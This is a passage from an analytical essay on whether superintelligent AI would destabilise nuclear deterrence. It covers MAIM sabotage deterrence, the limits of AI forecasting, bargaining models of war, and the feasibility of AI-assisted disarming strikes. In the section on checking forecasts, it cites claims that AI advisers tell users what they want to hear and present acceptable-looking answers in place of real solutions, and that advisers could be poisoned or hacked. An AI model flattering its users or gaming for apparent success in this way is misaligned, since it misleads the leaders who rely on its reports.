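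Threats of sabotage therefore become less credible as they become more severe. Governments already carry out cyberattacks on one another, so a threat to do so is easy to believe. A threat to launch a missile strike on American soil is harder to believe because the strike could lead to nuclear war, and IAPS notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without much happening afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that attitudes would change as governments came to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war, just as nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930 but later became accepted. They may be right, but attitudes would have to change in the leading state too, because a government that regards its AI project as legitimate will see an attack on it as aggression.

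### Whether the threat would stop a determined state

Even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state. Rehman and his colleagues pointed out that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. It may as well race and hope to avoid sabotage.

The decision is easy to write down. Suppose success would be worth *V*, the project costs *R*, and sabotage stops it with probability *s* and does further harm *K*. Giving up is worth 0. Racing is worthwhile when

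(1 − *s*)*V* > *R* + *sK*.

Let *V* be 100, *R* be 5 and *s* be 90 per cent. If sabotage does no further harm, the state gains 10 on average from the chance of success and loses 5, so it races. Deterrence works only if the attack does extra harm worth more than about 5.6. If sabotage works only half the time, the extra harm must exceed 90, nearly the value of the prize.

Under mutually assured destruction, *K* is the loss of the country's cities, so almost no prize would be worth the risk. MAIM's supporters want *K* to be small enough to avoid a wider war, which is why they recommend putting data centres in remote places. But a smaller *K* also gives the leading state less reason to stop, so the threat would work only if sabotage nearly always succeeded.

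Some critics go further and say that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, meaning that whatever the two sides chose, at least one would want to change its choice. They argue that superintelligence could bring almost unlimited benefits, so any chance of winning outweighs the damage from sabotage. A state would therefore race even while a rival was attacking its project, and restraint would never last.

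A literally infinite prize would not support this objection, because a state that holds back now but keeps a small chance of winning later also has an infinite amount to gain, so comparing the two options gives no answer. With large but finite payoffs, the formula above shows that a threat can deter if sabotage is reliable enough or harmful enough. A game with a limited number of choices and finite payoffs also always has an equilibrium, although it may require the players to act unpredictably. Root's model of the race has an equilibrium in which both countries sabotage each other. Critics still have reason to doubt that the stable outcome would be mutual restraint.

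Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede this. They say MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue, because the threat would push it towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the state ignored every warning, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". They don't believe a state would let things go that far. But if one did, those steps might well be the war MAIM was meant to prevent.

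### Projects that are hidden, hardened or already finished

The leading state could try to protect its project from sabotage by building underground or training its AI on computers at many separate sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would take a lot of time and money, slowing the project and letting rivals catch up. IAPS adds that China might plant hidden faults in American AI systems, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders might then be afraid to trust the AI with military tasks, which would make it harder for the United States to turn its lead into a decisive advantage.

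These replies, like the case for a verified ban, are strongest while advanced AI needs a few enormous data centres. A state could also avoid much of the delay by starting to protect its projects years before anyone thought superintelligence was near, when rivals would have less reason to object.

Hardening is also ambiguous. A rival may take heavy protection as proof that a state is bidding for dominance, even though a company would want much of the same protection against criminals, and a government would want it in case of a war over something else, such as Taiwan. Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, argues that the United States and China might even each benefit from strong security at the other's best laboratories, because it would stop terrorists and smaller states from stealing dangerous systems. IAPS lists the opposite policy for anyone who favours MAIM, which is to keep laboratories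 below the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see inside and stop the project with a cyberattack alone. But security weak enough to let Chinese intelligence in would probably let other thieves in too.

MAIM fails if one side finishes building superintelligence before its rivals attack. Mazarr and his colleagues argued that the winner could then block any later attack, which gives each side a reason to hurry through the final stage before others react. One reply is that recursion would take months or years, but that would give rivals time to attack only if they noticed when it began.

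Hendrycks and Khoja respond well to the complaint that MAIM lacks the features of nuclear deterrence, and to the demand for exact red lines. They are much less convincing on whether rivals could detect a bid for AI dominance in time, whether they would dare to escalate, and what they would do about a state that carried on regardless. On the evidence so far, MAIM describes a real way for states to delay each other's AI projects, but it does not give good reason to expect that delay without serious fighting.

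### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Critics of MAIM still need a way to stop a state that is falling behind from attacking. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford traces MAIM to the claim that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world. Leaders who did not believe this would have little reason to attack, so some alternatives to MAIM try to change what leaders fear as well as what they can do.

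Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, sorts a state's options into three approaches. One is to "protect and preempt" by making attacks unlikely to succeed. The state can intercept attacks, disguise or strengthen its facilities, or keep spare capacity at home and in allied countries. It can also attack the rival's weapons before the rival uses them, though this may start the war it fears. Mueller warns that a low chance of success does little to deter an attacker who loses almost nothing by trying, as with some cyberattacks.

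A state can instead "threaten and respond", promising to punish any attack. The American and Chinese nuclear arsenals probably discourage large strikes already. They do much less to discourage small intrusions, because nobody expects a nuclear response to one. Threats of punishment also work poorly against an attacker who expects to stay anonymous. Threatening the attacker's own AI projects is not enough either, because a state that is losing the race may be willing to sacrifice its weaker project to destroy a stronger one.

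To "reassure and reward" its rivals, the leading state would try to make peace more attractive to them than attacking. Mueller mentions Japan in 1941, whose leaders began a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse to them. The leading state could share technology, let outsiders observe its work, or even leave its AI facilities open to attack so that rivals could punish it for misbehaving. This last option is close to MAIM. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable enough, because its AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to private companies.

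Mueller thinks governments will have to combine the approaches, but some of their elements conflict. A well-protected data centre cannot also reassure rivals by being exposed to attack. An attack on a data centre near a city would kill many people, which makes a threat to retaliate more believable but is also why MAIM's supporters want data centres far from cities. Mueller favours measures that help one approach without harming the others, such as finding out who is behind a cyberattack and adding backup capacity. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. This is the opposite of a policy that IAPS lists for supporters of MAIM, which is to make China more worried about a race to superintelligence.

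Frelinger and Mueller develop the protective approach into a strategy they call AGI Rideout, which draws on the changes that made the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers more stable. They want the United States to be able to survive the transition to AGI whatever course it takes, and to leave later leaders as many choices as possible. The United States would not have to know when a rival was about to succeed, which avoids MAIM's hardest problem. But it would have to develop responses to new weapons quickly enough, and resilience might fail too if a rival's AI produced those weapons much faster than anyone could respond.

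In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium, which relies more on restraint. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would watch each other's progress closely. The United States would also keep investing in AI so that it did not fall far behind. Most of the effort would go into making society harder to damage, through better cybersecurity, stronger infrastructure and the ability to keep working during a disruption. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives an economic reason to build this resilience anyway, because even a modest advantage in coping with AI accidents could grow into a decisive competitive advantage.

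Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to solve the commitment problem. His strategy therefore depends on no state suddenly becoming dominant. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, sooner in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and its use in factories or armies. If so, neither side would face a single moment when it had to attack or submit, and MAIM would add danger for little benefit. But if one laboratory could pull far ahead within months, its rivals would take little comfort from a promise of restraint and would again consider sabotage.

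## Whether a machine could remove the uncertainty of war, and whether that would make war likelier

Attacking a nuclear power is a bad gamble largely because no one can be sure the attack would work. A machine that could predict which attacks would succeed might therefore lead to war even if it invented no new weapons. In the earlier example of a perfect forecaster, a government that would never have attacked on a 60 per cent chance of success did attack whenever the machine predicted success. That result depends on such forecasts being possible, and on only one side having them.

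### What no machine could know in advance

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon sets out several limits on prediction. He objects to what he calls "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if a writer may give AGI any power that physics allows, every defence fails and there is nothing left to discuss.

One limit on prediction is chance, as in Fearon's example of the general's private coin toss. A submarine captain who rolls dice to choose a patrol area likewise leaves no habits for a machine to learn. Physics might let a machine calculate how the dice will fall, but only with measurements it cannot get. Other facts are missing because nobody has recorded them. And some outcomes depend on so many small interactions that Fearon thinks no AI could predict them, such as whether the United States and China will be at war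 in 2028 or which numbers will win next week's lottery.

Better measurement does little to extend a forecast when small events have large effects. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post on LessWrong, examines whether human brains are this sensitive to small events. Single neurons and small networks of them can be chaotic in some circumstances but not others, and it is less clear whether the disturbances grow large enough to change what a person does.

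Someone has to order the retaliation, so an attacker would want to predict whether that person would do it. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who has written a book on AI and nuclear war, discussed whether such a war could be won in a 2023 interview on the radio station KBIA. He thinks some nuclear wars are winnable, but only against an adversary "willing to let you win", such as a president who mistakes a real attack for a false alarm until it is too late to respond. To rely on this, the attacker would have to forecast a decision that no leader has ever faced.

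These limits restrain an attacker less than they appear to, because it does not need to foresee every detail. Anyone can safely predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose, even though no machine can predict the winning numbers. An attacker that can block both roads does not need to know which one the general's coin toss will select. Suppose a submarine captain picks one of 20 areas at random and the attacker can search 19 of them at once. The attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding that submarine, and about a 77 per cent chance of finding all five if five captains each choose this way. If it can search all 20 areas, choosing at random no longer protects them. Randomising also hides a choice only until the captain acts on it, since a good enough sensor could find the submarine after it had moved.

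Private randomisation therefore increases the resources an attack requires, possibly beyond what the attacker has, but it does not guarantee that the attacker will remain uncertain.

### Problems too hard to compute

Even with all the necessary data, a computer might not be able to interpret it in time. *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, a 2025 RAND paper by Geist and Alvin Moon that Fearon cites, looks for limits of this kind in the laws of physics and in computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires.

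Geist's book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), applies complexity theory to nuclear war. Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), notes that military leaders have often expected technology to lift the fog of war. In 1996, the head of the US Air Force predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth, but nobody could do so by the end of 2025. Geist thinks better computers will not remove the reasons such predictions fail.

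One reason is that some of the data will be wrong. A sensor may be faulty, or an enemy agent may have planted a false report. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of which ones are unreliable, and cannot get that theory from more reports of the same doubtful quality.

The other reason is that extra data create extra work. Each new observation rules out some false accounts of the battlefield, but the computer has to reconcile it with all the other observations. Suppose a satellite photographs 20 identical trucks, and photographs 20 again an hour later. There are more than two quintillion ways to match the trucks in one photograph with those in the other. A well-known method quickly finds the best match between two photographs without trying every possibility. For three or more, nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think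 none exists. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) adds that even exponential improvement in computers cannot keep up with a problem whose difficulty grows faster than exponentially.

An attacker only has to find one country's launchers on one day, so it does not need a method that works in every case. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further and argues that complexity theory sets no practical limit on AI at all, because its results are mostly about fully general solutions to problems that grow without end. The milder claim, that a hard kind of problem can have solvable cases, is well supported. Finding the shortest route through a large set of points is one of the standard hard problems, yet by 2006 mathematicians had found the shortest route through a set of 85,900.

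Lin accepts this, and says the designer of such a system would have to be confident that its user will never meet one of the worst cases. That confidence is harder to justify in war than in route planning, because an enemy can add decoys and change its routines to make the problem as hard as possible.

Computers can also look for approximate answers, which often take much less computation to find. Some approximate methods are guaranteed to give an answer at least half as good as the best one. A plan sure to find half of the enemy's launchers could be very valuable in a conventional battle, but after a disarming strike the enemy would retaliate with the other half. Approximate methods often do far better than their guarantees, but an attacker who counted on that would again be relying on performance that nobody had proved.

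Fearon reads Geist as claiming that theory proves AGI could not combine sensor data well enough for a disarming strike. That claim seems too strong, since a real arsenal might be one of the easier cases. But the theory does give good reason to doubt that a bigger computer would be enough by itself.

### AI for the side that hides

The state under threat can use AI too. According to Karadeniz's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2025), another review of the book, Geist expects a "deception-dominant world" in which states build "fog-of-war machines". These would combine faked signals, false images, and physical objects made to fool an enemy's AI. The techniques that might find a submarine are also some of the best for hiding it, because a program that learns which signs reveal a submarine can be used to make a decoy that produces the same signs.

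Lin thinks the defender has an advantage here because it knows its own forces. It can simulate an attack on them to find out which countermeasures work, while the attacker must plan without knowing them. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes a series of RAND workshops in 2017 where AI researchers made a similar point. One group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track an enemy's launchers. A second group, which included an expert on systems that learn to produce convincing fakes, disagreed and argued that nearly all machine learning can be deliberately fooled.

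These arguments are strongest when both sides have similar AI. If only one state had superintelligence, its rival would have to design decoys to fool a system far more capable than any it could test them on. The rival would still know where its own missiles were, which is a large advantage. But it would not know which signs the attacker's machine had learned to look for, and a decoy that fooled its own analysts might not fool that machine.

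### Telling a good forecast from a confident wrong one

Suppose a superintelligent system estimates that a disarming strike has a 99 per cent chance of success. The estimate may be right, but a president deciding whether to strike needs a way to check it. Fearon thinks this would be very difficult, because such a strike happens once and nobody can rehearse it. He contrasts it with a national air traffic system, which runs every day, so engineers can see how often it fails.

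Forecasters are usually judged by their record. A leader would have to see 59 of a machine's predictions of success come true in a row to be 95 per cent confident that such predictions are right at least 95 per cent of the time. No state could fight enough nuclear wars to establish that record.

A superintelligent AI could test the parts of a war plan separately, but small chances of failure add up. Suppose 1,000 steps must all work. If each fails once in 10,000 attempts, the whole plan has about a 90 per cent chance of success. If each fails once in 2,000 attempts, the chance is about 61 per cent. Planners would need thousands of trials of every step to tell these two cases apart. Spare weapons would let the plan survive some failures, but not an error that affected everything at once, such as not knowing about a missile base.

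The president could also ask the machine for predictions that are easy to check, such as where a certain submarine will surface next month. A long run of correct answers would be real evidence that it could find submarines. But the enemy might behave differently in a war. Armed forces keep some radar and radio settings unused in peacetime so that nobody can study them, and a machine trained on peacetime data would have no record of these.

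So the president has to decide how far to trust the machine's picture of the war. Suppose the real chance of success is only 50 per cent if that picture is wrong. To reach the 95.5 per cent threshold in the earlier example, the president would have to be about 93 per cent sure the picture was right. The machine cannot settle whether it is right by reporting a higher confidence level, since a mistaken machine could do the same.

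The machine could also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the enemy's forces. Brundage, writing in Kreps and colleagues, notes that current AI systems give answers that suit their users' biases and sometimes produce what people will accept as a solution instead of solving the problem. Such a system might predict victory for a government that wanted a war. Many experts at the 2017 workshops feared that an enemy could corrupt even a very capable AI adviser by hacking it, poisoning its training data or feeding it false information.

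Leaders can become overconfident without a machine. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty justified by the evidence makes war less likely, but that certainty can make war more likely when leaders and advisers exaggerate how precise their information is. He expects this mistake most often when the officials who run a state's diplomacy have no part in making the estimates, or when its leader has no combat experience. A leader planning a surprise attack would have a reason to exclude those officials, to keep the plan secret.

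A superintelligent system might forecast much better than any general staff and still not justify the confidence that a first strike requires. Leaders might trust it anyway and start a war they were sure of winning, as the argument predicts, but that war could end in nuclear retaliation. Rivals could also overestimate the system. Geist and Lohn warn that a system for tracking launchers can be destabilising merely because it is perceived as capable, and that one that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that does.

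### Two kinds of doubt

If the forecasts were good and leaders were right to trust them, deterrence theorists and bargaining theorists would seem to disagree about whether removing doubt makes war likelier. Deterrence theorists value doubt because a government unsure that its first strike will work has a reason not to try it. Bargaining theorists, however, think doubt causes many wars, because two governments that disagree about their relative strength may find no settlement that both will accept.

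The two claims are about different unknowns, and it also matters who knows the answer to each. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war over it. The leading state has a new weapon, but neither side knows whether it works, and both think each side has an even chance of winning. Each expects 40 from fighting, so both would do better than war with any division that gives each side between 40 and 60.

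Now the leading state learns from its AI that the weapon works and that its chance of victory is 90 per cent, so it expects 80 from a war. Its rival still thinks the odds are even and will concede no more than 60, so they fight. If the rival had also known about the weapon, it would have expected to gain nothing from a war, and both would have preferred a settlement that gave the leading state between 80 and 100 to fighting.

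In this example, the states stay at peace when neither knows how powerful the weapon is, and go to war when only the leading state knows. When both know, they avoid war again, but the weaker state gives up nearly everything.

The leading state would prefer that settlement to a war, so it has a reason to share what it knows. But the rival would want proof, since a state whose weapon did not work would make the same claim. Proof would be hard to give if the weapon works only while it stays secret, or if the evidence is a forecast from the leading state's own machine.

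Shared knowledge also does not ease the commitment problem, since two governments can agree on exactly how strong each will be next year and still distrust each other's promises.

### Kreps's case for moving faster

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time will be before AGI arrives. In her chapter in Kreps and colleagues, she argues that states would then know something important was coming, but not how close their rivals were or how those rivals would respond to pressure. She draws on Robert Jervis's idea of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst. Her example is the early nuclear age, between 1945 and 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

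Kreps describes AGI as "cognitive infrastructure", a general tool for prediction and planning. It could estimate the economic effects of sanctions, the political effects of a blockade in the blockaded country, or the risk that a proxy war would spread. If rival governments ran similar simulations, they might agree on the likely consequences of a move even if they still distrusted each other. She suggests that governments and companies build their own systems and agree on common methods for testing them and reporting the results. She does not expect a single system under the United Nations.

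She therefore wants AGI to arrive quickly, as long as the main governments can follow one another's progress. She estimates it is 15 to 30 years away, so the murky period could be long. Brundage, in the same collection, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the period will be short, but he thinks that speed is dangerous because it leads companies and states to cut corners on safety.

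Kreps accepts that states face a real prisoner's dilemma, because one that revealed its progress could lose ground to one that kept its own secret. She replies that transparency can grow in small steps that others can check, such as tracking computing power and energy use. She also considers the objection that development could be slow and fragmented, producing a patchwork of secret systems that fail in unpredictable ways. Even shared systems could spread the same false assumptions to everyone, or make an error early in a chain of decisions that leads to escalation. She answers that armed forces should start testing the systems soon and agree beforehand on what to do when one goes wrong, much as they keep maintenance records for aircraft.

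These replies deal better with faulty machines than with the conflict of interest between the machines' owners. A simulation of a crisis is only as good as its information about each side's strength and what each would fight for, and governments have most reason to hide or misstate those facts. Kreps says states could take part without giving up control of their own systems. That makes it easier for them to join, but it also lets them withhold what the others most need to know.

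Her argument also assumes that most crises grow out of misunderstanding. A shared forecast could calm two states that each wrongly expected an attack, but it would do much less to calm two states that correctly saw that one would soon be able to defeat the other. If one state reached AGI first and kept it to itself, its forecasts would be private, as in the example that ended in war.

### When a rival's project is hidden

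A formal model supports Kreps's worry about the murky period. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, observe that most large, rapid shifts of power come from a decision to build new weapons, not from ordinary economic growth. If rivals can see that decision, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If they can't, a state may try to complete the shift before anyone notices. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is building weapons.

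As a simplified example, suppose a state would lose 20 by starting a secret project. If the project succeeded, the state would gain 50 and its rival would lose 100. The rival can always stop the project by attacking, but each side would then lose 30. If the rival can see the project, it will attack, so the state does not start.

If the rival cannot see whether the state is building, the stable outcome is for both sides to act unpredictably. If the rival never attacked, the state would have reason to build, and if the state always built, the rival would attack every time. Instead, the state builds 30 per cent of the time and the rival attacks 60 per cent of the time, so 70 per cent of those attacks hit a state that has no project.

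Even imperfect observation can prevent this. If the rival had a more than 37.5 per cent chance of discovering a real project, never raised a false alarm and attacked only when it had proof, the state would do better not to build. The rival would then have no reason to attack on suspicion.

In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, an earlier summary of the article, Monteiro states that when a large shift in power comes from military investment, preventive war requires uncertainty about whether a state has invested. Debs and Monteiro have also discussed the model in connection with the Iraq War. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because they believed it had banned weapons programmes, but investigators later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

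AI fits the dangerous version of the model because outsiders can see data centres more easily than what runs inside them. The peaceful version may also be harder to achieve than it was with nuclear weapons. It requires a government that can decide to stop, and companies may build advanced AI for commercial reasons without their government choosing to shift the balance of power.

Knowing more about a rival's intentions could have the opposite effect from knowing about its projects. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that is unsure whether a rising state is hostile and takes limited measures to contain it. These measures give a hostile state less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes easier to believe, and the declining state does not go to war even when the shift in power is large. It rationally fights only when it knows that the rising state's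 goals are incompatible with its own. A machine that could read intentions accurately might therefore prevent a war by showing that a suspected rival is not hostile, or lead to one by confirming that it is.

### Four cases

The most important unknown in a decisive, winner-takes-all war is whether the leading state could disarm its rival. The table shows what is likely to happen if only the leading state knows the answer, and if both states do.

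| Who knows | The rival's arsenal is vulnerable | The rival's arsenal is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leading state | War, by surprise attack | No war of conquest, but the rival may attack out of mistaken fear |
| Both states | Submission, or an early attack by the rival if it still has time | Peace over vital interests, with smaller conflicts still possible |

A. Nobody and other writers on decisive war have in mind a leading state that is privately certain its rival's arsenal is vulnerable, though they seldom say that the certainty has to be private. Such a state has a reason to strike before its rival learns of the danger and hides its weapons. It still needs a motive, and might prefer to wait if its lead were growing or if it could get what it wanted by other means.

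When both states know that the rival's arsenal is vulnerable, the result depends on when the rival finds out. If it finds out early, it can move or hide its missiles, which may make the arsenal secure again. If it finds out too late for that but can still launch, it has to weigh the harm from a nuclear war against the harm from whatever the leading state will demand. It is more likely to submit if the demands are moderate and it believes they will stay that way. If it finds out only after the leading state is ready, it has little choice but to submit.

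A secure arsenal protects its owner less well if the owner does not know that it is secure. The leading state may have learned from its own AI that a first strike would fail, but it cannot easily reassure its rival, since a state planning an attack would offer the same reassurance. The frightened rival might keep its missiles ready to launch at shorter notice or hand more of the launch decision to machines. Horowitz (2026) thinks this is already visible in how states approach military AI. So far, nuclear states that are more confident in their ability to retaliate seem less likely to adopt AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

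When both states know that the arsenal is secure, as Fearon expects, the leading state has no reason to try to conquer its rival. They could still fight over smaller things. India and Pakistan fought a limited war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Better forecasts might make such conflicts more common if they convinced both sides that the fighting would not spread.

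The rival may also know something that the leading state does not, such as the location of missiles that the leading state's sensors have missed. The leading state might then attack because it wrongly believes it would win. To prevent this, the rival should say that it has hidden weapons without revealing where they are. A state whose arsenal is vulnerable has a reason to make the same claim. If the leading state's machine cannot tell whether such a claim is true, the doubt gives even a vulnerable state some protection. But the secrecy that protects a state's missiles could also make others suspect that it is hiding an AI project, and in Debs and Monteiro's model that suspicion can be enough to cause an attack.

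## Whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear-armed state

If a rival's nuclear arsenal is secure, a state with perfect forecasts would learn only that it must not attack. Superintelligence could lead to a decisive war between nuclear powers only if it made such an arsenal vulnerable.

Besides finding the hidden submarines and mobile launchers, an attacker would have to hit the missile silos before their missiles launched. This is hard because many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, firing when their sensors detect an attack instead of waiting for the first explosion. The attacker would then have to shoot down any missiles launched by the forces that survived. Disrupting the victim's command system might give the attacker more time to do all this.

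In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, makes a detailed case that AI could bring a disarming strike within reach. Pimpale argues that such a strike has always been physically possible but too expensive to carry out at the necessary scale.

### The argument from cheaper weapons

The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side must spend to neutralise a weapon with what the other side spends to add it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptors needed to stop it cost $10 million, a state that tries to shield itself will run out of money before its rival does. If AI reduced the cost of interception to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the shield would become the better investment.

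Pimpale expects AI-assisted research to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. The scenario in his longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, does not require superintelligence either. In it, AI systems do most routine office work and programming, and the United States or China has a clear lead.

His evidence includes the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 or 22 per cent. Most of this spending pays for mental work that AI might do. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the cost of what they sell, including materials, factory work and launches.

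These figures alone do not support a tenfold saving. If AI eliminated research and administration costs, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require the remaining costs to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale expects large savings there too, because a component's price often reflects design and testing more than materials. For example, a star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

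That argument works well for equipment that companies make in small batches, but a disarming strike would need some equipment in enormous numbers. Mass production already spreads the cost of design over many units, so most of the remaining cost is for physical work, where AI without robots can help least. Pimpale himself considers mass production the main technical uncertainty, since much of the knowledge needed to run a factory is never written down.

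The plan would be easiest to carry out as a surprise attack in peacetime. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port, so the attacker would have to search for only a few submarines. But Pimpale thinks an attack would take months to prepare, and any leak could lead the victim to send its launchers and submarines out, which would make the attack much harder.

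### Finding submarines

The United States tracked Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. The submarines were noisy, and many had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic, where the US Navy had underwater microphones. An American admiral who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s later said his staff knew where all the Soviet submarines were. According to Pimpale, the United States has probably lost this ability against both Russia and China.

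Pimpale thinks AI could help restore it by combining many weak clues. Satellites might detect the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the water's surface, or use lasers to look deeper, while sonar and magnetic sensors could search from closer range. Underwater drones could then follow each submarine. He expects no single method to be enough, but much of the work of combining them is software, which AI is good at.

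Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that this would work well enough. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy points out that the search would cover tens of millions of square miles, and that seawater blocks radar almost completely. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide because neither hears the other. The defending state could also play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers, or jam the sensors. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

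Better software would not solve all of the drones' problems, either. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that they would have to run quietly for long periods on very little power, and that communicating underwater is difficult. Watching even the British and Chinese fleets, which must pass through known bottlenecks, would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well.

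Geography would protect each country's submarines differently. Russia and China tend to keep theirs in "bastions", areas near their coasts that their navies can defend. An American attacker would know roughly where to look but would have to search among enemy ships. American submarines patrol the deep ocean, so China would need to search most of the world's oceans. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, passes on a suggestion that the three countries could hide missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A lake would keep out enemy ships but give satellites a much smaller area to search.

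Pimpale replies that no country could redesign its submarines as fast as an AI-equipped rival could improve its sensors. This may be true, but decoys and new patrol routes do not require a redesign. With four submarines at sea, the attacker would also need an almost 99 per cent chance of destroying each one to reach the 95.5 per cent threshold in the earlier decision rule, even if nothing else went wrong. A single surviving submarine could carry dozens of warheads, and Winter-Levy puts the maximum at about 200.

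### Tracking mobile launchers

A missile launcher on a road is much easier to see than a submarine. Radar satellites can already pick out moving objects the size of a truck, and the United States plans to start launching a network of them in 2028. Pimpale considers finding these launchers the part of a disarming strike most likely to succeed technically.

Winter-Levy agrees that finding launchers is a task that suits AI. States already collect more images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine, and China displays its launchers in parades, which provides pictures for training a program to recognise them. In unclassified studies, the attacker usually bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so narrowing that area saves some of its limited supply of warheads.

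But the attacker has to hit the launcher as well as see it. Horowitz points out that the launcher keeps moving while its position is being sent to a commander and then to a missile, and while the missile is in flight. In open country, the area it could have reached grows with the square of the delay, so after 30 minutes the attacker has to cover 36 times as much ground as after five. Continuous tracking would solve this only if it kept working through the last few minutes, while the victim was trying to disrupt it.

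The countermeasures can be very simple, and a state does not need AI as good as its rival's to use them. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Lalwani mentions netting over roads and decoy vehicles that look and move like launchers. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites, which would leave gaps in coverage.

Pimpale estimates that covered roads could hide mobile missile launchers from most satellites and would take only weeks or months to build. The attacker could develop sensors that see through the covers, and the defender could respond with sealed tunnels. Each step would raise the defender's costs, until launchers were no longer a cheap way to protect missiles. But he accepts that many launchers would probably survive an attack on a fully protected network, so he sees an advantage in developing the sensors secretly and striking before the tunnels exist.

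This makes mobile launchers a weak point only for a state that has not prepared, and the same is true of the peacetime garrisons. A government that feared a surprise attack could keep more launchers on the move, but this would cause more wear and more accidents and make its rival more nervous.

### Disabling command and control

An attacker might also try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and communications links. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, which might survive even a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken a command system, and the hardest to assess.

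Pimpale notes that Anthropic's model Mythos can already find software vulnerabilities. He still thinks an attacker is unlikely to break into a nuclear warning system outright. He expects AI to be more useful for delaying the victim's response or making its officers doubt what their screens show.

Evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute test AI models' hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. A high score is good evidence that a model could break into similar networks, but weaker evidence that it could break into a nuclear command system. The AI starts a range test with some connection to the network, whereas nuclear states keep much of their equipment air-gapped, or physically separate from outside networks. Evaluators can also reset the range and let the AI try again, while an attacker who makes a mistake against a real nuclear system may not get another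 chance.

A cyberattack can damage machines that have no internet connection, as the computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, did at an Iranian nuclear plant. But Stuxnet targeted one industrial process, and the damage was useful even though Iran later repaired it. An attack on nuclear command would have to work at a chosen moment, across several separate networks, against a state with other ways to send a launch order.

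The attacker also couldn't properly rehearse such a cyberattack. As Winter-Levy explains in the 80,000 Hours interview, testing malware on the real system could look like the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would have to build a copy, which could be only as accurate as its knowledge of some of the world's most secret networks. It would also need to keep its access undetected for a long time, and a routine software update might end that access. Meanwhile, the defender could use AI to find and fix the weaknesses the attack relied on.

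Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, recommends stricter air gaps and printed tables of random codes for messages that have to go by radio. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people inside the system, but he thinks a world with such an AI would have worse problems than nuclear weapons.

The effects of even a successful cyberattack would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that disrupting the command system might delay a response by minutes or hours, giving the attacker longer to hunt for the remaining weapons. That could help against launchers and silos. But a hidden submarine can wait, so the attacker would still need to find it even after cutting its communications. British submarines carry a sealed letter with the prime minister's instructions for what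 to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

### How many weapons would survive

Suppose a state has 100 launchers, and an attacker's chance of destroying each one does not depend on what happens to the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
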